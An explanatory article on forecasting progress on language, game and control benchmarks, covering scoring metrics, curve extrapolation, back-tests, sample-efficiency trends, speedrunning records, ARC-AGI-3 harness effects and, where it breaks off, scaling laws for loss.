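# Forecasting progress on natural-language processing benchmarks

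## What does it mean to forecast progress on a language benchmark?

Natural-language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems to read, translate and produce human language. Researchers track progress in the field with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare a new system with older ones on the same items. The best published score at a given date is the state of the art. Forecasting progress on a benchmark means predicting results that no system has yet achieved, such as how well the best system will translate in two years or when some system will answer nine exam questions in ten. Forecasters have done this with some success for chess. It is less clear whether progress on language tasks can be forecast as reliably as progress on games and simulated control, partly because language tasks have little in common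 with one another.

### What a score measures

Translation is an early example of a task that is hard to score, because a sentence has many good translations and so there is no answer key. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) described a metric called BLEU that instead measures closeness to one or more human reference translations. BLEU separately calculates what share of the machine's single words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a reference. A repeated word counts only as many times as it appears in a reference. If the reference is "the dog sleeps by the fire" and the output is "the the the the", two of the four words count and none of the word pairs do. The BLEU score is the geometric mean of the four shares (the fourth root of their product) multiplied by a brevity penalty, which equals 1 for output as long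 as the references and shrinks exponentially for shorter output.

A BLEU score therefore measures overlap, and only indirectly quality. Papineni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and English speakers' ratings of translations from Chinese. That figure is based on only five translators, three machines and two humans, and is probably high largely because of the gap between the humans and the machines of the day. According to *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, an overview that draws on talks at a 2021 conference, BLEU can no longer reliably identify the best among strong systems, yet 82% of machine-translation papers from 2019 and 2020 used no other metric.

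Newer automatic metrics have not solved the problem. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on a yearly translation contest in which one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one. Human raters placed it considerably lower. The organisers also write new test sets each year, and in 2025 they deliberately chose harder documents because current systems had become so good. This improves the contest, but it means that forecasters cannot directly compare last year's scores with this year's.

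A multiple-choice test is much easier to score. The metric is accuracy, the share of questions a system answers correctly. Random guessing would earn 25% with four options, and this score is called the chance level. The practical maximum is somewhat below 100%, since answer keys contain mistakes and some questions have no agreed answer. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* recommends that benchmark builders publish how often human annotators agree with one another, because this sets a ceiling for any model. However, a model that picks up clues about how annotators tend to disagree may score above that ceiling without understanding the questions any better.

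Free-form answers, such as summaries or advice, have no answer key and no natural maximum score. One way to evaluate them is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. The public website Chatbot Arena does this and converts the votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of comparisons. These ratings have no upper limit, but they measure a model only relative to the others in the pool, so "1,400 in two years' time" is not a well-defined level of ability.

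### Four things one might forecast

Most public interest is in the best score at a given date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) places a model on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher, so the record score never falls. Larger training runs, better algorithms and better harnesses all raise it. A harness is the prompts, tools, settings and scoring code used to test a model, and a better one can raise the record by a large margin without any change to the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple harness, while the best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

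A company deciding how much to spend on its next model instead needs to forecast what score a given amount of training compute will produce. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. This forecast depends on how the models are built, not on calendar time. Pimpale and colleagues point out that a curve relating compute to scores for one family of models leaves out algorithmic advances in other families, and so would underestimate later scores. Such forecasts are also hard to make in practice because developers no longer disclose the compute used for most leading models.

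Forecasters can also predict a model's score on one task from its scores on others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that takes a new model's results on a few benchmarks and uses correlations across benchmarks and models to predict its scores on the rest. Strictly, these predictions are not about the future, since the model already exists and someone could pay to run the test. They help with next year's scores only if a forecaster already has next year's scores on the other tasks.

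The remaining question is when a score will pass some threshold. This uses the same curve as a forecast of the best score, but solves for the date instead of the score. People who need to prepare for a capability usually want this date. Pimpale and colleagues resampled their data 10,000 times to get a spread of dates on which software agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Errors in these forecasts are measured in months instead of points, and the same error in points becomes a larger error in months when scores rise more slowly. If the record climbs 15 points a year, a forecast that is 3 points off misses the date by two to three months. Near the top of the scale, where the record may gain only 3 points in a year, the same error shifts the date by a year.

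### Three curves and a worked example

An extrapolation fits a curve to past results and reads off its continuation. A linear extrapolation adds the same number of points every year. An exponential one multiplies by the same factor every year, and one can apply it either to the score, which then accelerates, or to the share of errors, which then shrinks ever more slowly. A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, has the shape of a flattened S: slow at first, steepest halfway, slow again near the top. Its formula is

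y(t) = c + (M − c) / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where y is the score, t is time, c is the floor, M is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a sets the position in time. The formula looks less convenient than it is. Let p = (y − c)/(M − c), the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling. Then the logit of p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)), equals a + bt. A logistic forecast is a straight-line forecast on a stretched scale, where the step from 90% to 95% of the way up counts for more than the step from 50% to 55%. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* lists the logit among its candidate transformations for just this reason, as models bunch together near the ceiling of easy benchmarks and near the floor of hard ones.

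On a test with four options per question, the best score might rise from 40% to 55% in a year. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the rescaled scores are (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20 and (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40. Their logits are −1.39 and −0.41, a gain of 0.98. If the logit rises by the same amount the next year, it reaches 0.58, which corresponds to a rescaled score of 0.64 and a test score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.64, or 73%. Another year at that rate gives 87%. Extending the original scores in a straight line gives 70% and 85% for the same two years.

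Now suppose a tenth of the answer key is wrong, so a system with perfect knowledge would score 90%. The divisor falls from 0.75 to 0.65, the rescaled scores become 0.23 and 0.46, and the same procedure gives 71% and 82%.

| Curve through 40% and 55% | After one more year | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| Exponential growth of the score | 76% | 104% | 143% |
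| Exponential decline of errors | 66% | 75% | 81% |
| Logistic, floor 25%, ceiling 100% | 73% | 87% | 95% |
| Logistic, floor 25%, ceiling 90% | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Logistic, floor 0%, ceiling 100% | 69% | 80% | 88% |

All six curves pass through both known points. Exponential growth can be ruled out because it would take the score past 100% within two years, but the past results alone give no reason to prefer any of the other five. The straight line and the ordinary logistic curve stay within 3 points of each other for two years, so one could hardly tell them apart from a short record. Ignoring the floor set by guessing lowers the two-year forecast from 87% to 80%, a larger change than the faulty answer key makes.

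The ceiling has its greatest effect on dates. The ordinary logistic curve reaches 85% after about 1.8 years and the capped one after about 2.5. The ordinary curve reaches 90% after 2.3 years, but the capped one never reaches it.

Forecasters can't observe a benchmark's ceiling before systems get near it, so they have to assume it or take it from another source. Pimpale and colleagues set it at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks whose scores can exceed 1. For RE-Bench they used 1.67, an average of what the benchmark's makers thought achievable. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) addresses a related problem, how an agent's score grows as it spends more hours on a single task, and uses a separate ceiling for each task. Scores at 2 and 4 hours are not enough to determine three unknowns, so the method adds information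 from other tasks in the same category. With the ceiling handled in the same way, a logistic curve in the logarithm of time had a median relative error of 10.9% at 12 hours, almost the same as the 10.7% for a curve of a different origin.

### Checking a forecast

Waiting to see whether a forecasting method works can take several years, so forecasters run back-tests, in which they hide the later results, predict them from the earlier ones and measure the error. Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted their curves to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted them to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. A back-test is less reliable if the forecaster has already seen the later results, because they may pick the curve or benchmark that happens to do well.

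A forecasting method's error should also be compared with that of a baseline forecast, a simple prediction that the method must beat to be useful. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) compares two baselines on 19 openly available models and 12 datasets of dated items. One predicts that a model's next score will equal the mean of all its past scores. The other, persistence, predicts that it will equal the latest score. Persistence had an error about a third smaller on yearly data and about a fifth smaller on monthly data. The choice of baseline alone can therefore make a method look good or bad.

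Thomas and colleagues forecast how well an unchanging model would perform on increasingly recent text, where scores can rise or fall. The state of the art on a fixed benchmark can only rise, so a persistence forecast, which assumes the latest score will stay the same, will nearly always be too low. Beating that forecast therefore proves little, and a straight-line trend is a fairer baseline.

The most common measure of error is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between each prediction and its outcome, ignoring the sign. If the best score in the example turns out to be 72% after one more year and 80% after two, persistence, which predicts 55% both times, has a mean absolute error of 21 points. The error is 3.5 points for the straight line, 4 for the ordinary logistic curve and 1.5 for the capped one. Some researchers use the root-mean-square error instead, squaring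 the gaps before averaging them and then taking the square root, which gives large misses more weight. The ordinary logistic curve has a root-mean-square error of 5 points.

How large an error is tolerable depends on how much the scores vary. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested whether a language model can predict benchmark scores from a written description of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.7 points for tasks from 2023 and 2024, and 14.8 for tasks from 2025. Guessing the average score every time would have been off by 21.4 and 23.0 points, so the descriptions did contain useful information, though hardly enough to base plans on.

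R-squared includes a comparison of this kind. It equals 1 minus the sum of the forecast's squared errors divided by the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the mean of the outcomes. A perfect forecast scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a forecast worse than the mean scores below 0. In the example, the capped curve scores 0.84 and the ordinary logistic curve scores −0.56. The logistic curve scores below 0 even though it missed by only 4 points on average, because the two outcomes are close together and their mean is therefore close to both.

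A high R-squared on past data shows only that a curve fits those data, so a forecaster should want a back-test, which compares predictions with results not used to fit the curve. Every curve in the table has an R-squared of exactly 1 on the two points used to fit it, including the one that predicts 143%. A high R-squared can also mislead with real data. Pimpale and colleagues found that straight lines from training compute or release date to a general measure of ability, such as Elo, all had an R-squared above 0.91. But when they back-tested the full chain from compute through Elo to benchmark scores, its root-mean-square error was nearly 20 points, the worst of the six methods they tried.

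### The 2020 research agenda

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) did much to establish forecasting language benchmarks as a research problem in its own right. The study asked experts which questions a young field should tackle first. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then respond again. The researchers invited 32 people with a background in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen answered the opening questionnaire, and twelve went on to rate the resulting questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

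The experts rated how best to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question, with a mean of 4.62. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also call it the most feasible in their main text, but it scores 3.84 for feasibility in their table, where five other questions score above 4. Among the methods, extrapolation scored well, with 4.07 for importance and 4.4 for feasibility. The question of how effective long-term forecasting can be, meaning forecasts beyond five years, had the lowest feasibility, at 2.13. The experts showed less interest in language. They rated the importance of what NLP means for AI capabilities at 3.34 and of why progress is faster on some metrics than on others at 3.40, both below the average of 3.83.

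These numbers deserve only modest weight, though the survey is a fair record of what one small group thought was worth doing in 2020. Participants could skip items, so the 4.62 comes from eight people and the rating of extrapolation from six. The team wrote in the forum post announcing *Forecasting AI Progress* that most of the 15 participants belonged to the community around the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

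The agenda also proposed an experiment that was more useful for language. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested forecasting the score on SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language-understanding tasks that its creators meant to stay difficult for longer than its predecessor, GLUE. The forecast would be for a set date, such as 1 January 2021, and would use two inputs: the size of the largest trained model, in parameters (its adjustable numbers), and the size of the largest cleaned dataset, in gigabytes. A forecaster would first extrapolate both inputs to the chosen date, then use past models to estimate how the score depends on them. The aim was to split a hard forecast into easier ones.

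Forecasting from the inputs is attractive because both may follow steadier trends than the score. But it adds a second source of error, since the relation between inputs and score has to hold for models larger than any in the data. SuperGLUE was also a short-lived target, because models soon passed the human score on it. A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems, and there is then little left to forecast.

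In the agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues were cautious about predicting scores from inputs such as compute. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their loss, the average penalty for predicting badly, tends to fall smoothly as compute grows. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that task-level indicators are often not as smooth, and that nobody understood well what a given loss implied for performance on future tasks. They added that extrapolation had a good record for technology in general, but that no evidence showed the same was true for AI. Florian Dorner, who co-wrote the agenda, went on to measure trends in how quickly game-playing and control systems learn.

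## How predictable have game and control benchmarks been?

Chess is the usual example of machine progress that people could see coming. Programs have entered rated tournaments since the 1960s, on the same scale as human players. Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised that scale to turn the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score per game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss:

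E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's lead in points. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game a player's rating moves in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one. A 200-point lead means the same thing among beginners as among grandmasters.

In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of successive chess programs alongside those of human champions. Extending the programs' line would have shown it crossing the champions' line before the end of the decade. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The extrapolation was successful, but it is only one case, and the match took place only about two years after the book came out.

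A steady trend can also have several causes. Dorner's *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) reports that Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) attributed about half of the progress in computer chess, computer Go and physics simulation to better hardware. Forecasting chess ratings therefore partly meant forecasting computer prices and budgets, which happened to follow steady trends too.

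Go also has fixed rules and a rating scale, but its experts predicted progress much less accurately. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that machines might need another ten years to beat a top professional on equal terms. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. AlphaGo combined a new method with far more hardware than earlier programs had used, so both of Grace's sources of progress departed from their earlier pace.

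### Learning speed in Atari games and simulated control

The most systematic study of trends in games and control, by Dorner, concerns how much practice systems need rather than how well they eventually play. It covers deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Each step of experience is called a sample. Samples are quick to collect in a computer game but slow to collect on a real robot, which can also break.

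Dorner defined sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples a system needs to reach a chosen score on a chosen task. If one system needs 200 million frames of a game and a later one needs 50 million, efficiency has doubled twice. Halving the samples needed is easier to interpret than doubling the score on a fixed number of samples, because nobody can say whether twice the score on a game means twice the skill.

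The study covered three sets of tasks. The first was 57 games for the Atari 2600 console, which researchers run in a simulator. Since every game has its own points system, they convert each result to a human-normalised score:

100% × (system − random play) / (human − random play).

If random play earns 200 points, a human tester 1,200 and the system 700, the system gets 50%. The testers were professionals with about two hours of practice on each game, so 100% is far below the limit; human world records have a median of 4,400%. Dorner used the median over all 57 games because a few games with enormous scores often dominate the mean. But the median does not change when systems improve only on the hardest games.

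The simulator is deterministic, so a system could earn a high score by memorising one sequence of moves. The protocol Dorner used therefore starts each game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. Other researchers take different precautions, such as making the simulator sometimes repeat the previous action, so results under different protocols are not strictly comparable. Dorner left several papers out of parts of the analysis because their protocols were unclear.

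The other two sets consisted of simulated control tasks, mostly making a jointed body walk or run. In the state-based tasks, the system receives the exact state of the simulation, such as joint positions, while in the pixel-based tasks it receives only images and has to infer the state from them.

Dorner took data from training curves in published papers rather than running new experiments. These curves plot a system's score against the amount of experience it has had, and Dorner recorded where each curve first reached the chosen score. Every paper counted as a measurement of the state of the art on its publication date, even if it set no record, so that periods without new records would flatten the trend. Fitting an exponential curve to these points gave doubling times of 10 to 18 months on Atari, 5 to 24 months on state-based control and 4 to 9 months on pixel-based control.

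The ranges reflect differences between tasks and between target scores. Dorner also tried two other ways of fitting the curve, one using only the papers that set records and one following the record continuously up to August 2020. The table shows some of the results. DQN and C51 are Atari systems from 2015 and 2017 whose final scores served as targets.

| Task and target score | Doubling time, all papers | Record-setting papers only | Continuous record |
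|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, score of DQN | 10.8 months | 8.2 months | 12.2 months |
| Atari, score of C51 | 17.8 months | 1.2 months | 42.6 months |
| Hopper (state-based), 1,000 points | 24 months | 19.3 months | 20.3 months |
| Hopper (state-based), 3,000 points | 8 months | 5.7 months | 7.2 months |
| Humanoid (state-based), 6,000 points | 4.8 months | 4.8 months | 6.1 months |
| Cheetah Run (pixel-based), 800 points | 9.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.8 months |
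| Walker Walk (pixel-based), 400 points | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 4 months |

The method of fitting makes little difference for most tasks, but for C51's score it gives doubling times as different as 1.2 and 42.6 months. Over three years, the faster rate would multiply efficiency by about a billion, while the slower one would not double it. Dorner explains that this record changed only once in three years, so one early or noisy result could determine the slope. The choice of target can also matter. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the doubling time is 24 months with a target of 1,000 points and 8 months with a target of 3,000.

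### Stagnation, tuning and the single-sample forecast

A doubling time is an average, and progress on Atari was uneven. It almost stopped in 2016. C51 was only marginally more efficient than a predecessor published over a year and a half earlier, but it introduced a new approach, in which the network estimates the whole range of rewards an action might bring instead of just the average. Rapid improvements followed. But the efficiency record on the full set of 57 games was set in 2018 and still stood when Dorner finished collecting data in August 2020. A forecast based only on 2016, or only on the following year, would have got the trend badly wrong.

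Some of the measured progress came from researchers changing their goals. Rainbow, an Atari system from 2017, became more than ten times as sample-efficient when other teams retuned its settings for learning from little data. Dorner expects diminishing returns from such tuning, so a trend that includes it may slow once people have tried the obvious settings.

Atari scores also depended heavily on the amount of practice. The largest projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015, about 39 days of continuous play, to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years (Dorner's text mistakenly gives the first figure in hours). The best median score doubled about every 12 months when systems could use any number of frames, but only about every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more frames. The other half includes the effects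 of more computing power and better algorithms. As with Grace's result for chess, forecasting the score requires forecasting the resources used to achieve it.

Most combinations of task and score had only a little over ten data points, and the pixel-based benchmark had existed only since 2018. Dorner illustrated the limits of extrapolating such trends with Walker Walk, in which a simulated body learns to walk from images. If the trend continued, a system would reach 400 points after a single sample within six and a half years. At 4.5 months per doubling, that period contains about 17 doublings, enough to reduce a requirement of some 160,000 frames to one. Dorner considers learning consistent behaviour from one sample most likely impossible, so the exponential trend has to break down at some point, but the curve can't be used to predict when.

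All of these doubling times describe data that Dorner used to fit the curves, and none comes from a back-test. The study therefore showed that exponential curves fitted many past records well, but not whether they could predict new ones.

### Results after 2020

Later Atari results allow a rough check of Dorner's trend. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which plans using a learned model of the game. After about two hours of play per game, it came close to the performance DQN had reached with 500 times as much data. DQN's results appeared in February 2015, about 80 months earlier. Dorner's 11-month doubling time for DQN's score implies a 155-fold gain in data efficiency over that period, so EfficientZero was ahead of the trend by a factor of about three. Its result implies a doubling time close to nine months.

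This is a respectable result for an extrapolation across a 155-fold change, but the comparison is rough. EfficientZero's figure covers only 26 Atari games, which earlier researchers had picked partly because existing methods could learn them, while Dorner's covers 57. Researchers had also shifted their attention towards learning from little data, as Dorner had already observed for 2019, and that may explain some of the acceleration.

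Progress then looked slower. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues published *Bigger, Better, Faster*, whose system reached about human level on the same 26 games from the same two hours of play. It needed less computation than EfficientZero but scored about the same. If efficiency had kept doubling every 11 months, a system should by then have matched EfficientZero with less than a third of the data. Perhaps one could have, but researchers usually fix the amount of data and compare scores, so they rarely find out how much data a system needs to reach a given score, as Dorner's measure requires. The two results are compatible with a long-run trend of roughly this speed, but they do not confirm it or support precise forecasts a year or two ahead.

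### Forecasts of speedrunning records

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) carried out the kind of test that Dorner's study lacked. Their main data came from speedrunners, people who try to finish a video game as quickly as possible under agreed rules. A public website keeps their record times. Erdil and Sevilla took 25 categories, each covering one game under one set of rules, with at least 50 records per category and 1,731 in all. That is far more than any machine-learning benchmark offers.

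They found that improvements shrink in a regular way. If R(n) is the nth record time in a category, then

ln(R(n) / R(n+1)) ≈ A × n^β,

where A sets the size of the first improvement and β the rate at which later ones shrink. This is a power law. Across the first 50 records β averaged −0.93, so the 20th improvement is typically about half as large as the 10th. The value is awkwardly close to −1. Below −1 the improvements add up to a limited total and the record approaches a floor above zero, while at −1 or above the formula lets it fall towards zero. No one can finish a game in no time, but the records alone do not reveal where the floor is.

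For the first test, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the sizes of 1,481 later improvements. They gave each category its own A and β but assumed that the categories resemble one another, which helps where data are scarce. The model's mean absolute error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for predicting no improvement. That is a very weak baseline, because the test included only occasions when someone broke the record. An average of recent improvements, weighted towards the latest, had an error of 0.68%. The model also had a lower squared error, the main measure, than that average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

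The second test was closer to a real forecast. Erdil and Sevilla started from the date of one record and predicted what the record would be eight weeks later, whether or not it had been broken by then. They simulated the waiting times between records and the sizes of the improvements, using only data available at the starting date. The error was 3.17%, against 3.99% for assuming no change, and the difference was highly significant. Assuming no change was a fair baseline here, since a record often stands for eight weeks. With good enough data, forecasts of game records can therefore beat a simple baseline, at least over two months.

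The waiting times also suggest why such trends may not last. If every attempt were a random draw from a fixed pool of possible performances, a record in the top 10% would take about ten attempts to beat, and the next one, typically in the top 5%, would take about twenty. On average, each wait would be 2.7 times as long as the one before. Erdil and Sevilla instead found that waits in speedrunning and machine learning stayed about the same or lengthened slowly. Players and researchers must therefore be getting better or making many more attempts, and a forecast of records assumes that this will continue.

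### The same method on machine-learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla then applied the model to results up to November 2021 from Papers with Code, a website that collected machine-learning scores. They used benchmarks scored between 0% and 100% and measured improvements on the logit scale. For 254 benchmarks with at least four successive records, they hid the last improvement, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the size of the hidden one. The model's mean absolute error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for predicting no improvement.

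This test was easier than the one in speedrunning, although the result sounds like a larger success. The model had to predict only how large the last improvement was, not when it would come, so it could not give a score for any particular date. Predicting no improvement was again certain to be wrong. Scarce data also made it hard to construct a moving average, which had been the stronger baseline for speedruns.

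The benchmarks had an average of only 3.8 improvements each for fitting the model, and none had more than 12. With so little data, Erdil and Sevilla could not tell whether improvements shrink by a power law or exponentially, since a model with exponential shrinkage had an error of 10.8%. The two models make quite different predictions over a long series of records. β was about −0.6, meaning that improvements shrank much more slowly than in speedrunning. Erdil and Sevilla took this as weak evidence that the benchmarks were far from their limits.

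Individual improvements varied widely around the trend. The model's 95% interval runs from about one-seventh to about seven times the predicted improvement. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that about one in 50 improvements should be ten times as large as recent ones. They also noticed that a few speedrunning categories switched abruptly from slow to fast progress. Forecasters would most like to know about such breaks in advance, but the data contained too few to model.

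### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of games, had a break of this kind within months of its release. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests in abstract reasoning, introduced it in March 2026. The games are small and turn-based, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls, rules and goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, ten members of the public tried each game, and the developers kept only games that at least two of them completed.

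If a typical successful human needs h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² on that level, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the final score is an average over all the games. The ratio h/a resembles Dorner's measure, since both fix an achievement and count the experience needed to reach it. A major difference is that Dorner's systems practised the game they were tested on, while these models use what they learned elsewhere to play a game they have not seen.

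When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives 0.4% for the later GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by late July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, using the foundation's Standard harness.

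In March nobody could have predicted this from a trend, because the leading scores were all within half a point of zero. By late July there was a trend, but the forecast depended on the choice of curve. A straight line from 0.50% to 30.2%, continued for six weeks, gives about 40%. A logistic curve through the same two points gives about two-thirds, close to the actual 62.7%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report from December, puts the best score on the Standard harness at 81.2%, for Claude Fable 5.2. By then the same logistic curve would have reached 98%. The report comes from a minor outlet, but if its figure is correct, the curve's success in September owed much to luck.

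Part of the jump comes from the scoring rule. A system that finishes every level scores 4% if it takes five times as many actions as a human, 11% if it takes three times as many, 25% if it takes twice as many, and 100% if it takes the same number. The foundation also stops a system after five times the human number of actions, so a slower one gets nothing for that level. Gradual improvement in learning speed would therefore produce scores that stay nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply.

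The improvement may also have been sudden. ARC Prize staff observed that leading models usually play a game about as efficiently as a human once they work out how it functions. In the run with the second harness, described below, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that systems able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people. If a model comes to understand each game suddenly, its total score can rise quickly once it understands many of them.

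### How the harness changed the score

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at a lower cost than the 62.7% run.

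OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make the finding credible. OpenAI also estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on these games, so a score of 100% is well above ordinary human play.

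TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread after the launch, including through TNW's own coverage. Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol. The comparison with March is slightly less certain. The March setup was also minimal and carried the model's replies forward, but ARC Prize's report on Astra does not say whether anything else changed. Even so, a small change in setup is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.50% to 62.7%.

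The foundation kept special harnesses off its main ranking because a harness can raise scores on one game without helping on another. In early tests, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. A forecast of ARC-AGI-3 scores therefore has to specify the harness, and a trend that mixes harnesses may mostly reflect which harness each team used.

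### Features that help forecasting

Stable rules keep old results comparable with new ones. A common scale lets a forecaster combine results from many systems and years, and an open-ended score means the forecaster doesn't have to guess where progress will level off. Chess comes closest to having all three. Speedrunning has stable rules and a natural unit, but its score isn't open-ended because no record can fall to zero. The other benchmarks lack more of these properties than speedrunning does.

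| Benchmark | Are the rules and setup stable? | What is the scale? | Is the score open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Elo points | Yes |
| Speedrunning | Yes, within a category | Time | No, there is an unknown floor |
| Atari | Games yes, evaluation protocols no | 57 points systems, normalised to human play | Mostly |
| State-based control | Several versions of the same tasks | Different points for each task | Varies by task |
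| Pixel-based control | Mostly | 0 to 1,000 points on every task | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games yes, harnesses no | Squared ratio of human to system actions | No |

A forecaster can sometimes get around these defects by changing the measure. Dorner avoided the incompatible points systems by counting samples instead of points. But no system can learn from fewer than one sample, and the fastest trends were heading toward this new limit.

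The number of past records matters at least as much as the scale. Erdil and Sevilla had dozens of records per speedrunning category, Dorner typically had around ten papers per task, and ARC-AGI-3 had almost no history when its scores rose sharply. Even with a long history on a good scale, a forecast can fail when a new method arrives together with a large increase in computing power, as happened in Go.

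The benchmarks that people study are also a favourable sample. Dorner chose tasks that many researchers used, and notes that popularity probably correlates with sustained progress. Tasks on which systems stalled attract fewer papers and leave fewer data points. For instance, Dorner found three benchmarks for physical robots, but too few teams had published results on them to measure a trend.

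## Can task scores be forecast from how well a model predicts text?

A language model's loss is its average penalty for badly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Measurements of loss form a long, finely graded series that can be compared across models of very different sizes. If the text is "the dog ate my homework" and the model gave "homework" a probability of 1/8, the penalty for that token is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. With a probability of 1/2, the penalty would have been 1 bit. Researchers average the penalties over a large sample of text that the model did not see in training.

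Perplexity converts the loss into a number of choices. A loss of 3 bits per word is a perplexity of 2³ = 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, so the perplexity is e raised to the loss.

### Why loss falls smoothly

On a test of 500 questions, each marked right or wrong, the score of a model that gets about half right has a standard error of more than 2 percentage points. Loss can be averaged over millions of tokens, and it gives partial credit on each one. If a larger model raises the probability of a difficult word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, its loss falls even though its first guess is still wrong. Training also minimises loss directly, but improves test answers only as a side effect.

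The result is regular enough to fit with a formula, called a scaling law. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from a form that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had used in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. If α and β were both 0.25, halving the second and third terms would take 16 times as many parameters and 16 times as much data. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so it would need 256 times as much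 compute.

The same compute can go into a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in about equal proportion, which in Gadre and colleagues' experiments meant around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models for much longer than this, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. To include such models, Gadre and colleagues wrote M for the ratio D/N and assumed that α equals β. Since C = 6ND, N is then √(C/6M) and D is √(CM/6), and the formula becomes

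L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η, with η = α/2.

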